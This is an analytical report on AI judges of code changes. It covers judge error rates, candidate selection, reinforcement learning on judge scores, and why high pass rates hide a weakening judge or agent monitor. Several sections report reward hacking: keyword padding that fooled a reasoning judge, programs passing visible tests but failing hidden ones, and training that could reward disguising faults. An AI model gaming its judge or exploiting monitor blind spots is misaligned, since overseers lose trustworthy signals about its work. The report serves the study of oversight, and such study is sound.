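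Size alone is a poor guide to choosing a judge. In the study by Guo and colleagues, Qwen3-235B caught 28% of the faulty patches when it received an organised but unchecked summary of the evidence, while Llama-3.1-8B, with about a thirtieth as many parameters, caught 70%. This shows that a larger model may be far more inclined to accept patches, but it doesn't make Llama the better judge, because a judge can catch many faults by rejecting nearly everything.

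The evidence for using stronger judges is better when the problem is shared errors. In data from Goel and colleagues, the marks given by the three largest judges correlated less with a model's similarity to the judge (0.35 to 0.45) than those given by most smaller judges (0.60 or more for five of the other six). Capable judges seem to rely more on whether an answer is right, even though capable models increasingly make the same mistakes.

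Even a more capable judge can't look up a rule that nobody wrote down. In Anthropic's bug-finding tests, telling Claude Mythos 5 which rule the code should follow nearly doubled the number of bugs it found, with no change to the model.

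## What happens when changes are selected or trained to please the judge?

A judge's verdicts can also influence which changes get written and kept. A team may have its coding model write several patches for each issue and keep one that the judge rates highly. A developer may also use the judge's score as the reward in reinforcement learning, to train the coding model to write patches that score well. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) treats selection and training as two uses of the same scoring procedure, and *SWE-World* (2026) builds one model for both. That model reads a patch and the project's tests, predicts the test results without running anything, and passes or fails the patch. Both uses favor patches with high scores, even when a score is high because the judge made a mistake.

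### Choosing among several candidates

Take the invented judge that accepts 50% of wrong changes and rejects 5% of correct ones, and suppose that 20% of the coding model's patches are wrong. The team has the model write patches until the judge accepts one. The chance that the accepted patch is wrong is

*wm* / [*wm* + (1 − *w*)(1 − *f*)] = 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.76) = 11.6%

The formula doesn't include the number of candidates. If the candidates are independent, an accepted eighth candidate is as likely to be wrong as an accepted first one. Extra candidates only raise the chance that the judge accepts something, from 86% with one candidate to 98% with two. A perfect selector would gain much more from them, since with four candidates, all would be wrong for only 0.16% of issues.

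Real candidates aren't independent, because some issues are harder than others. Suppose instead that the model always solves four issues in five and never solves the fifth. The share of wrong candidates is still 20%, but retrying now raises the share of accepted patches that are wrong.

| Candidates allowed per issue | Accepted patches that are wrong, independent candidates | Accepted patches that are wrong, one issue in five unsolvable |
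|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.6% | 11.6% |
| 2 | 11.6% | 15.8% |
| 4 | 11.6% | 19.0% |
| 8 | 11.6% | 19.9% |

When an issue is unsolvable, the model keeps writing wrong patches until the judge accepts one. The real effect could be stronger, because judges seem more lenient on hard issues. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* covers 35 sets of agent-written patches for 250 issues. In that study, judges accepted failed patches more often when fewer other agents had solved the issue. The study treats this pattern as descriptive, not causal, because mistaken labels could also contribute to it.

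Widening the search can also change the quality of the candidates. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reviews Long and Rinard's results for SPR and Prophet, two repair programs that predate language models. Plausible but wrong patches outnumbered correct ones by orders of magnitude, and a larger search space led to fewer correct repairs when the program stopped at an early plausible patch. Those ratios may not hold for language models, which usually write a correct patch far more often.

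A judge that gives scores could do better, because the team can take the highest-scoring candidate instead of the first acceptable one. Ties remove much of this advantage. In Landesberg's experiment with four chat responses per prompt, the judge could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 values. At least two responses tied for the top score on 99% of prompts, and the judge picked the best response 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

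On 500 of the prompts, selection by GPT-5.2 achieved 69.4% of the improvement that perfect selection would have made, while selection by Llama-3.3-70B achieved 18.6%. However, most of those candidates came from different models or different instructions, which makes them easier to tell apart than several patches from one coding model. When Landesberg drew all the candidates from a single model, the judge achieved only 2.2% of the possible improvement, although that pilot had just 24 prompts. Direct comparison, which had helped so much with two responses, was less reliable with four. Comparing every pair did worse than scoring for both judges tested, once Landesberg accounted for the tokens used.

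Code changes can be selected without a judge. *A Single Patch Is Not Enough* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes PatchFusion, a program that looks for edits shared by several candidate patches and builds the final patch from them. On SWE-bench Verified it solved 426 of 500 issues, which was 96.2% of the number possible with those candidates and more than any test-based or model-based selector in the comparison. Agreement between candidates is useful evidence when their mistakes differ, but it would favor a wrong patch if most of them misread the issue in the same way. Issues were counted as solved based on the benchmark's own tests, so some of the 426 patches may pass those tests and still be wrong.

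### When a higher score stops meaning better work

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the classic measurement of this effect for language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Collecting human opinions at every step would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of people and called its score the gold score. They trained smaller models, called proxies, on its preferences. Then they optimised responses against a proxy, either by picking the best of up to 60,000 responses or by reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score.

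The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues describe the gold score in terms of *d*, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the selected or trained outputs have moved from the original model's. For picking the best of *n* responses, the divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, and the gold score is

*R* = *d*(α − β*d*)

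For reinforcement learning it is

*R* = *d*(α − β log *d*)

Here α describes the early gains and β describes how quickly the proxy's errors reduce them. With best-of-*n* selection, the gold score peaks at *d* = α/2β, and further selection makes the responses worse. Proxies trained on more data produced higher gold scores and a smaller decline.

Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall that Gao and colleagues observed. If a score is true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, the real share of an apparent gain is the variance of quality divided by the total variance, the same kind of ratio as Anand's reliability. That share shrinks as the candidates become more alike in quality, but the real gain never turns negative. A fall requires another kind of error, such as very high scores for unusual responses that aren't good.

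*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) also accounts for the amount of data. In its theory, which closely fits its experiments, the achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of either the divergence or the logarithm of the number of human comparisons, whichever is smaller. When the number of comparisons is the limit, doubling the gain requires raising that number to its fourth power, for example from a thousand to a trillion. The result applies to reward models trained on preferences, whereas most judges of code are general-purpose models that follow a prompt.

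### Why a group of accepted changes teaches nothing

Reinforcement learning applies this pressure repeatedly to the model that writes the changes. In a common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model writes several answers to the same task and the judge gives each answer *i* a reward *r*ᵢ. The training program then calculates an advantage for each answer:

advantage = (*r*ᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

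Training makes patches with a positive advantage more likely and patches with a negative advantage less likely. If the judge accepts seven of eight patches, each accepted patch gets an advantage of 0.38 and the rejected one gets −2.65. If it accepts all eight, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) points out that the group then contributes nothing to the gradient, the direction in which training moves the model.

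If verdicts are independent, the chance that all eight changes in a group pass is the acceptance rate to the eighth power. That chance is 30% at an acceptance rate of 86%, and 55% at 92.75%, the invented judge's rate when only 5% of changes are wrong.

These figures are probably too low because tasks differ in difficulty. If the model always solves four-fifths of the issues and never solves the rest, the acceptance rate is still 86%, but 53% of groups get identical verdicts. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) proves that such variation can only increase the share of groups with identical verdicts. In one run on school mathematics problems with groups of four, the answers were all right or all wrong in 69% of the logged groups.

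DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards uniform groups and samples new ones. *MR-IQA-2* (2026) reports the effect of this on a model that rates image quality. About 16% of the model's GRPO groups were uniform, and replacing them slightly improved accuracy but required 1.87 times as many samples and about 40% more training time. For the invented judge at a 92.75% acceptance rate, avoiding uniform groups would take about 2.2 times as many samples. Still, only 34% of its rejections would be justified, as before, because the discarded groups consist almost entirely of accepted changes.

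### What remains to be learned from

When a judge either accepts or rejects each code change, the coding model's expected reward is the share of its changes that the judge accepts. The model can raise that share by fixing faults or by avoiding false alarms, where the judge rejects a good change. The balance between these two methods shifts as the model improves.

| Wrong share *w* | Acceptance rate | Increase from fixing every fault | Further increase from avoiding every false alarm |
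|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 72.5% | 22.5 points | 5 points |
| 20% | 86% | 9 points | 5 points |
| 5% | 92.75% | 2.25 points | 5 points |

Writing correct code accounts for 82% of the reward still available when half the changes are wrong, but 31% when one in twenty is wrong. The rest comes from learning what the judge wrongly objects to. Some of this learning may be harmless, such as learning to explain an unusual but valid approach.

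Disguising a fault is worse, and this judge rewards it slightly more than a repair. Fixing a wrong patch raises its chance of acceptance from 50% to 95%, while hiding the fault completely would raise it to 100%. But hiding a fault may be harder than fixing it, so the higher possible reward doesn't mean that training will produce patches that hide faults.

Purely random mistakes by the judge would slow learning but not misdirect it, because the judge still accepts correct patches 45 percentage points more often than wrong ones, and the random errors average out over enough samples. Learning goes wrong when the errors depend on something the model can control. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this distinction by writing the judge's score as true quality plus bias plus noise, and defines reward hacking as training that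 increases the bias.

If a judge is lenient toward every solution to a task, the leniency partly cancels out, because the group mean rises along with every score. *X-Coder* (2026) makes this point about faulty tests in its training data, and adds that errors don't cancel when they depend on the solution. Judges do repeat errors. In Zhu's test with science answers, five of the 130 checklist items accounted for 25 of the judge's 85 mistakes. A model in training could learn to skip those five items and still get credit for them.

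The spectrum effect may also raise *m* as the coding model improves. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* found that, among failed patches for the same issue, judges were more likely to accept those from agents with higher success rates. If the same happens during training, fixing faults earns even less than the table suggests.

### Small differences and errors at the top

Judges that return scores instead of verdicts can fail in a similar way even without exact ties. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that training is slow when a reward model gives nearly the same score to all the outputs the language model is likely to produce. Their lower bound on the time needed for a given improvement is inversely proportional to the cube root of the variance of the scores, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises the bound tenfold. This holds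 even if the reward model ranks every pair of outputs correctly.

One test of the theory trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters on several reward models, using another model's scores as the truth. A reward model that ranked every pair of outputs correctly but scored them close together produced slower improvement than reward models that ranked only about 60% to 66% of the language model's output pairs correctly but spread their scores more widely. The less accurate reward models worked better only at first. With longer training, true quality levelled off sooner with them and could fall.

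GRPO partly avoids the problem of small differences by dividing by the standard deviation, but this enlarges trivial differences along with real ones. If a judge gives seven patches a 10 and one a 9, the patch with the 9 gets an advantage of −2.65, the same as if the judge had rejected it outright. Anything that shifts a score between 9 and 10 can then have a large effect on training.

Accuracy matters most among the answers with the highest scores, as Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, show for a standard form of training. In the ideal solution, the trained model's probability of giving an answer is proportional to

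original probability × exp(*r*/β)

where *r* is the answer's reward and β is the strength of a penalty for moving away from the original model. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and β is 0.1, an answer with a reward of 1 has its probability multiplied by 148 times as much as an answer with a reward of 0.5. A judge that confuses poor answers with mediocre ones does little damage, because training makes both rare. One that confuses excellent answers with merely good ones determines what the trained model produces.

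Zhang and colleagues calculated what happens when a reward ranks the best answers in reverse order and the others correctly. The results look acceptable under light optimisation but collapse under heavier optimisation. A reward that ranks only the top 10% of answers correctly comes close to the best possible result.

Actual judges were weakest in this part of the range. GPT-4.1 wrote checklists from the prompts alone, and scores based on them agreed with its own preferences on 66.2% of pairs from a weak model but only 40.3% of pairs from a stronger one. The second figure is below 50% because the study counted ties as errors, and two strong answers often tie by meeting the same criteria.

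### Evidence from training and optimisation

The experiments on code are few and hard to interpret. *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (2026) re-examines an evaluation of a base model and two versions trained with GRPO, one on test results and one on a strong AI judge's scores. The judge-based evaluation score stayed high even though the generated code had deteriorated. A syntax check, which tests only whether code follows the rules of its language, would have exposed the problem. Records of the original model files and the software that ran them are missing, so the study can't identify the cause, and it doesn't attribute the collapse to GRPO or reward hacking. The study is stronger evidence that a judge can miss a collapse in code quality than that training on a judge causes one.

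*Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) used a mathematical proof checker instead of a language-model judge. A coding agent had to write a patch for the project and a small verified program that captured the behaviour an issue required. In one training variant, the share of fully verified programs rose from 84.4% to 89.9%. The share of patches that passed hidden tests went from 62.4% to 68.8%, but that trend was indistinguishable from chance. The reward included the hidden tests as well as the proof, so the difference can't be explained by training on the proof alone. The result shows that an agent can improve reliably on a strict check without improving as reliably on the patch.

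Clearer evidence of gaming comes from a process that rewrites prompts and leaves the model unchanged. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), an automatic optimizer found that a judge of written reasoning favored certain keywords. It changed the prompt so that every explanation began with a standard passage full of those words. The passage added no meaning, but the pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%. Tuning a judge led to a similar problem when a prompt for assessing code repositories matched human labels 80% of the time on the 15 directories used to tune it, but only 51.9% on the full set of 54 repositories.

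The rise and fall that Gao and colleagues described also appears with current judges outside code. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained a model on checklists of medical criteria and tested it on a separate medical benchmark. The checklist score climbed to 72%, while the benchmark score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and had fallen by step 600. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), models trained with small judges as the source of reward all reached very high rewards, while their scores from a stronger judge declined. The decline was milder when the training judge reasoned before scoring.

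Training on tests can also lead to gaming. In *hacktrace* (2026), seven of ten baseline runs ended with programs that passed at least 90% of the visible tests but under 2% of the full set. These attempts don't always succeed, though. *X-Coder* found signs of gaming in 60 of 700 programs by a model trained on tests, mostly memorised sample answers, and 59 of the 60 failed every hidden test.

### Ways to keep the reward informative

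One remedy is to update the criteria as the answers improve. Zhang and colleagues gave a model the two highest-scoring answers to a prompt, asked it what distinguished them, and added the difference to the checklist. In a medical example, two answers had tied until the new checklist required urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis. Repeating this with four pairs of strong answers raised accuracy on the stronger model's answers from 40.3% to 49.2%. When the pairs were also more varied, the model trained with the resulting checklists scored 0.351 on HealthBench, a benchmark with criteria written by experts, compared with 0.300 for the original checklists. Overoptimisation still happened, though it began later than with the original checklists.

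Other methods make the criteria harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* leaves out a random part of the checklist at each training step, so the model's target keeps changing. *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for defects in the checklist and repairs them before training starts. Neither method can add a requirement that nobody thought to include.

Harder tasks make the rewards within a group differ more often. If half the patches are wrong, the invented judge accepts all eight in only 8% of groups. Even if the harder faults raise its wrong-acceptance rate from 50% to 70%, fixing every fault would still increase the reward by 12.5 points, compared with 2.25 points on the easy tasks at the 50% rate. But the model has to solve the tasks at least some of the time. If all eight patches are wrong, any differences in their rewards come from the judge's mistakes, and training favors the wrong patches it accepted.

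Forcing the judge to rank the answers also removes ties. *AgentTune* (2026), a training toolkit, has an option that scores a whole group of answers in one prompt and requires a strict order. Eight equally correct patches would then get different rewards, and the model would learn whatever determined their order. *RLPF* (2026) avoids this by ranking correct programs by measured speed, which works when the team wants faster code.

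Mixed rewards combine the judge's score with other evidence. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses a checklist-based grader to assess how a coding agent works and unit tests to assess its final patch. *AgentTune* can add a fixed rule to the judge, such as capping the score at 0.2 when an answer shares no words with the documents it should be based on. A similar rule for code could withhold the judge's reward from any patch that fails to compile or breaks an existing test.

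Such a rule stops a persuasive comment from earning a reward for broken code. It also means that the judge's score matters only among patches that pass the tests. In the Django experiment, the Claude reviewers accepted about half of the wrong patches that passed the tests, even at high effort.

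## What can oversight conclude when almost every change passes?

People who oversee a coding model through a judge usually track the share of changes that pass. If that share stays above 90% for months, it shows that the judge rarely blocks good changes, but not how many wrong changes get through. A judge that catches half of the wrong changes can have nearly the same pass rate as one that catches a tenth. A high pass rate therefore doesn't support the natural conclusion that the code is good and the judge is catching the exceptions.

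### How a judge can decline unnoticed

The invented judge rejects 5% of correct changes and accepts 50% of wrong ones. When 5% of incoming changes are wrong, it passes 92.75% of all changes. If its wrong-acceptance rate *m* then worsens to 90%, the pass rate rises only two points, to 94.75%, because the 40-point increase in *m* affects only the 5% of changes that are wrong. Youden's *J* falls from 0.45 to 0.05. Out of every 10,000 changes, the judge now accepts 450 wrong ones instead of 250.

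To find out whether a team would notice, compare the pass rate in a period before the decline (*A*₁) with the rate in a period after it (*A*₂). The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false signal when nothing has changed. The number of changes needed in each period is then about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*A*₁(1 − *A*₁) + *A*₂(1 − *A*₂)] / (*A*₁ − *A*₂)²

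For the invented judge, that is about 2,300 changes before the decline and 2,300 after it. The number grows quickly as the code improves:

| Wrong share *w* | Pass rate when *m* is 50% | Pass rate when *m* is 90% | Changes needed in each period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 72.5% | 92.5% | about 50 |
| 20% | 86% | 94% | about 220 |
| 5% | 92.75% | 94.75% | about 2,300 |
| 1% | 94.55% | 94.95% | about 49,000 |

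If 5% of changes are wrong, a company that handles 7,000 changes a month would have enough data in ten days. A team that handles 100 a month would need almost two years of data from before the decline and as much from after it. The formula also assumes that nothing else affects the pass rate, but a new project or a different mix of tasks could easily move it by two points.

A judge can get worse when the supplier replaces the model behind it, someone lowers its effort setting to save money, or the remaining faults become harder to spot. In the Django experiment, Opus accepted 45% of the wrong patches at high effort and 67% at low effort, with the same false-alarm rate. If a team switched from high to low effort when 5% of its changes were wrong, its pass rate would rise by only 1.1 percentage points. To detect that rise, the team would need about 9,300 changes from before the switch and as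 many from after it.

### Four explanations for the same rise

Detecting the rise doesn't reveal its cause. A team that believes its judge is stable will attribute a higher pass rate to better code. With *m* fixed at 50%, a pass rate of 94.75% implies that only 0.6% of changes are wrong, so the team would conclude that its coding model now makes a ninth as many mistakes as before. At least three other explanations fit the same number:

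| Explanation | *w* | *m* | False-alarm rate *f* | Pass rate | Wrong changes accepted per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5% | 50% | 5% | 92.75% | 250 |
| Better code | 0.6% | 50% | 5% | 94.75% | 28 |
| Fewer false alarms | 5% | 50% | 2.9% | 94.75% | 250 |
| Laxer judge | 5% | 90% | 5% | 94.75% | 450 |
| Worse code and a laxer judge | 10% | 92.5% | 5% | 94.75% | 925 |

A larger sample would only make the 94.75% more precise. To choose between the explanations, the team needs separate evidence about the judge's errors or the errors in the code. If it could identify the wrong changes and look only at those, about 20 from each period would be enough to detect a rise from 50% to 90% in the share the judge passes.

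A flat pass rate isn't reassuring either. If the share of changes that are wrong doubles from 5% to 10%, and the share of those the judge accepts (*m*) rises from 50% to 72.5%, the pass rate stays at 92.75%, but the judge accepts 725 wrong changes per 10,000 instead of 250.

### Regressions, ties and growing volume

A weakened judge also makes problems in the coding model harder to detect. Suppose an update to the model doubles the share of its changes that are wrong, from 5% to 10%. With the original judge, the pass rate would fall by 2.25 percentage points, and the team would need about 2,400 changes in each period to detect the fall. With the weakened judge, the pass rate would fall by only 0.25 points, and the team would need about 128,000 changes in each period.

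A judge whose *J* is still 0.45 can reveal a sudden collapse in code quality. If half of the changes became wrong, its pass rate would drop from 92.75% to 72.5%, which the team could detect with about 50 changes. The weakened judge's pass rate would drop only from 94.75% to 92.5%. A steady pass rate can therefore rule out a collapse, but only if the team has recent evidence that the rate would drop if one happened.

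Comparisons between good models tend to end in ties for the same reason. Suppose a team gives the judge 500 changes from each of two models, and one model is wrong 5% of the time. With *J* at 0.45, the other model would have to be wrong about 17% of the time for the team to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Giving both models the same tasks can help, because some of the variation between tasks cancels out. If the scores still tie, the team will probably choose the cheaper or faster model, which may make twice as many mistakes.

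The worse model can even rank higher. Suppose the judge wrongly rejects 5% of the first model's correct changes but only 2% of the second's, perhaps because it is biased toward the second model's style. Then 92.75% of the first model's changes pass, compared with 93.2% of the second's, even though only 5% of the first model's changes are wrong and 10% of the second's are.

Percentages also don't show growth in volume. If a team goes from 10,000 changes a year to 31,000 with the same judge and the same share of wrong changes, its pass rate stays at 92.75%, but the number of wrong changes it accepts rises from 250 to 775. If *m* also worsens to 90%, that number rises to 1,395, more than five times the original, and the pass rate goes up by two percentage points.

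### Figures that Claude judges at Anthropic

Anthropic uses its Claude models to measure Claude's own work. *When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic published in June 2026, reports how often sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, succeed. A Claude judge counts a session as a success if the agent clearly did what the user asked and needed no corrections. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months.

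A judge that passes 76% of sessions isn't saturated, and drift in its standards is unlikely to explain such a large rise. Suppose that four in five sessions had really failed throughout and that the judge always rejected 5% of the successful ones. To produce the rise, the judge would have had to go from accepting about 9% of failed sessions to accepting 71%, which someone reading the sessions would probably have noticed. The rise is therefore good evidence that Claude improved, but weaker evidence that the true success rate is 76%, because the article gives no error rates for the judge. Once the pass rate reaches the nineties, a much smaller drift could explain any further gain.

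Anthropic also reports that its staff have been correcting Claude, redirecting it or taking over from it less often over the past year. This gives the judge's verdicts some support. But people also make fewer corrections when they check less carefully, and a session without corrections is more likely to count as a success. Corrections could therefore fall and the success rate rise even if some faults were going unnoticed.

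Anthropic did test its judge for bias on another measure. A Claude judge that could see how each session turned out compared the researcher's next step with a model's suggestion at 129 moments when the researcher had gone down an unproductive path. The judge preferred the suggestions of Mythos Preview, the best model tested in April 2026, 64% of the time. On a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher's next step had been strong, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. A judge that always favoured the model would have failed this check. The check doesn't measure the judge's error rates, since some of the models' suggestions may have been better.

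Anthropic also uses Claude to automatically review every proposed change to its codebase before merge. In a retrospective analysis, the company found that this review would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chat service, and missed the rest. Catching a third is a real gain, because these bugs had already got past the company's engineers and whatever checks it used at the time, so they were probably harder to spot than most.

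The retrospective doesn't show how good the reviewer is overall, because the article gives no false-alarm rate, which is needed to calculate *J*. A reviewer that objected to a third of all changes at random would also catch a third of the bugs. The retrospective also doesn't show how many faults get through today, when the code comes from a different author. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, so the reviewer may now miss some of the same faults as the author.

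### An index that Anthropic's models rated

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of AI's share of the company's AI research and development. The index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, AI works closely with people, and at AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, which cites the index's basis in Slack messages and other work records, Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February.

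Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges both the lack of standard methods and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work.

February's low figure limits how often the rating model could have wrongly credited Claude with leading work that people led. If it had done so for 5% of that work, the index would have shown about 5% even if Claude had led nothing, so the rate of false credit in February must have been no more than about 1%. If the rate stayed that low, false credit could explain very little of August's 26%.

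However, the work had changed by August, when more than 90% of it was at AL3 or above. Most of the work that Claude didn't lead was therefore only one level below AL4. Telling AL3 from AL4 is harder than recognising work that a person did alone, so the rating model may make more mistakes, which would be another case of the spectrum effect. To check the August figure, people would need to rate a sample of borderline work themselves.

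The same disclosure describes an automatic monitor with a pass rate much closer to 100% than that of any code judge. It screens the actions of Anthropic's research and engineering agents before they take effect. In August it analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked about 21,000, or one in 47,000. Suppose one decision in a million is harmful and the monitor goes from missing half of these to missing 90%. It would then block 400 fewer harmful decisions a month, reducing total blocks by about 2%, which normal variation could easily hide.

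A second system looks for problems afterwards. Mint reports that it flags about 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week for more automated review, and that about 50 of the highest-priority cases, or one in 2,000 flagged transcripts, reach people. Automated review therefore determines almost everything people see, and the small number of cases that reach them can't show that the rest were harmless.

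Outsiders can examine only some of the evidence. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had extensive access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. According to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even the evaluators couldn't settle every question. Readers therefore have to rely partly on METR's judgment.

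### How human review thins out

Human reviewers could in principle catch what an AI judge misses, but they have less time for each change as the volume grows. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a business-software company whose chief technology officer told staff in June 2025 to use AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

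The company reached its target, but not until the tenth month. Compared with early 2025, the total number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them had grown 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. Review changed as follows:

| Share of pull requests with | Before the rise | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
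| A human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Within months of the target's announcement, automated review covered more pull requests than human review did. Combined with the growth in volume, these shares imply that the number of pull requests with a written human review rose by about two-thirds, while the number with no human review rose about ninefold. The typical reviewer still wrote comments on about three pull requests a month, but approved about twice as many without comment as before.

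He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. The merge rate gradually declined from 91% to 85%, and the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. After merging a pull request labelled as AI-written, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository within two weeks than to open a new feature.

The researchers (He and colleagues) warn against reading too much into these results. The merge rate is a weak measure of quality when the review process behind it has changed. The share of changes that are reverted can also fall while reversals increase, if the total grows faster. At April 2026 levels of AI use, reversals per developer had risen 1.4-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. Unnoticed defects lead to neither reversals nor fixes. The researchers list defects, incidents and long-term maintenance costs among the things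 their measures miss. The company also had many new projects and no limits on spending for AI tools, so the same shift may look different elsewhere.

### Faster decisions in a million pull requests

A much larger study, *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026), also finds a gain in speed without a matching gain in its measure of quality. It analysed 1.02 million reviewed pull requests from 207 GitHub projects and compared three periods in each project: before AI reviewers, after the arrival of reviewers that only comment on changes, and after the arrival of agents that can also look up context and run tools. It then grouped the projects by how quickly they had adopted each kind.

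| How the project adopted AI reviewers | Days to a decision per 1,000 lines, before AI reviewers | With agents |
|---|---|---|
| Gradually | 8.5 | 6.0 |
| Rapidly, once agents arrived | 10.4 | 5.9 |
| Rapidly, before agents arrived | 5.4 | 5.3 |

The first two groups sped up significantly and the third didn't. Part of the apparent gain may come from measuring review time per line of code, which makes reviews of larger changes look faster. In the two groups that sped up, reviews with agents consistently involved larger changes, although the overall share of very large changes stayed about the same.

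To assess quality, Zhong and colleagues counted "review smells", warning signs in the review process such as a missing description or a decision that takes more than two days. After AI reviewers arrived, 69% to 76% of pull requests that only people reviewed had at least one smell, compared with 78% to 94% of those where AI was involved in the review. The percentages varied by group and period.

Most of the difference comes from a single smell, which occurs when the same reviewer handles at least half of an author's pull requests. It affected 16% of pull requests that only people reviewed, but an average of 60% with the earlier AI reviewers and 53% with agents. A team that sets up one AI reviewer to read everything will trigger this smell however well the reviewer works. Relying on one reviewer is risky because any fault it can't detect will get through every time, but the smell rate doesn't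 measure how many faults get through.

The study also shows how human approval can come to depend on an agent's review. In 75% to 95% of reviews that an agent started or that involved several agents, the agents inspected the change and posted a summary, and a person replied with one short comment. In one example, a person wrote, "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me," and the change was merged. The project's records would show both an AI review and a human one, but the person may have added little to the agent's check.

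Neither study had an independent record of which changes were wrong, so neither can show whether people or AI reviewers missed more defects than before, or whether replacing one with the other let more defects through.

### The case for automated review

The best argument for an automated judge is that many changes would otherwise get no visible review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that AI agents had written for GitHub projects with at least 100 stars, a sign of popularity. Of these, 61% had no recorded review, 23% had reviews only from AI agents, and 16% showed some human participation.

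Someone may have read some of the 61%, because a maintainer can inspect a change without leaving a comment. Who wrote the changes may also matter less than the project's habits. In projects with pull requests from both people and agents, Duma and colleagues found visible human participation in 31% of people's pull requests and 30% of agents'. The type of participation differed more. Instructions to an AI tool made up 26% of human comments on agents' work, compared with 2% on people's work.

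Even a mediocre judge helps with changes that nobody else reads, and it can review the last change of the day as carefully as the first. At the prices in the Django experiment, 10,000 reviews by Opus at high effort would cost about $1,200. If 5% of the changes were wrong and the judge stopped half of those, each wrong change stopped would cost just under $5, not counting the time spent on false alarms.

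The calculation is different when the judge replaces some human review. Suppose that, at the company in He and colleagues' study, human reviewers catch half of the wrong changes they comment on and none of those they approve silently. Suppose also that the judge's misses are independent of theirs, and that wrong changes are no more likely than correct ones to get either kind of review. With *m* at 50% throughout, the company would have missed about 73% of wrong changes before the shift to automated review and about 52% after it. That would have been a clear improvement, but with three times as many pull requests, the number of wrong changes missed could still have doubled.

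If *m* had risen to 90% by April 2026, the company would have missed about 82%, more than before the shift. On these assumptions, automated review makes up for the lost human attention only if *m* stays below about 78%. Anthropic's reviewer is below that limit, since it would have missed about two-thirds of the bugs in the retrospective. In practice the limit is probably lower, because people and judges tend to miss some of the same hard faults, and a person who trusts the judge's summary may look less closely.

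He and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for how many changes people review and how thoroughly, decide in advance which changes can go in without human approval, and keep track of the code that people no longer read. These records would show where a company depends entirely on its AI judge, and therefore where it would do the most damage if the judge got worse.

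## Can tests, maintainers and production records supply the missing signal?

To tell whether the code has improved or the judge has become laxer, a team can run tests, ask maintainers, or wait to see what goes wrong after merge. Each helps, but each has limits. Tests, like judges, pass some bad changes and fail some good ones. Maintainers often disagree with one another, and production records cover only the changes that the judge accepted.

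### How SWE-bench grades a patch

A test runs code on a chosen input and checks the result. The tests in SWE-bench, the parent benchmark of SWE-bench Verified, come from the pull requests that originally fixed the issues. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), each task has two sets of tests. One set fails on the old code and passes once the issue is fixed. The other passes both before and after the fix, so it catches a patch that breaks something else. The model receives the issue and the old code but not the tests, and its patch counts as correct only if it passes every test in both sets.

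For SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500. Even after this review, the tests have a wrong-acceptance rate *m* and a false-alarm rate *f*, as a judge does, because developers wrote them to check one particular fix rather than every possible fix.

### Stronger tests from the official fix

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, tried to lower the tests' *m* with a two-stage program in which GPT-5 writes new tests.

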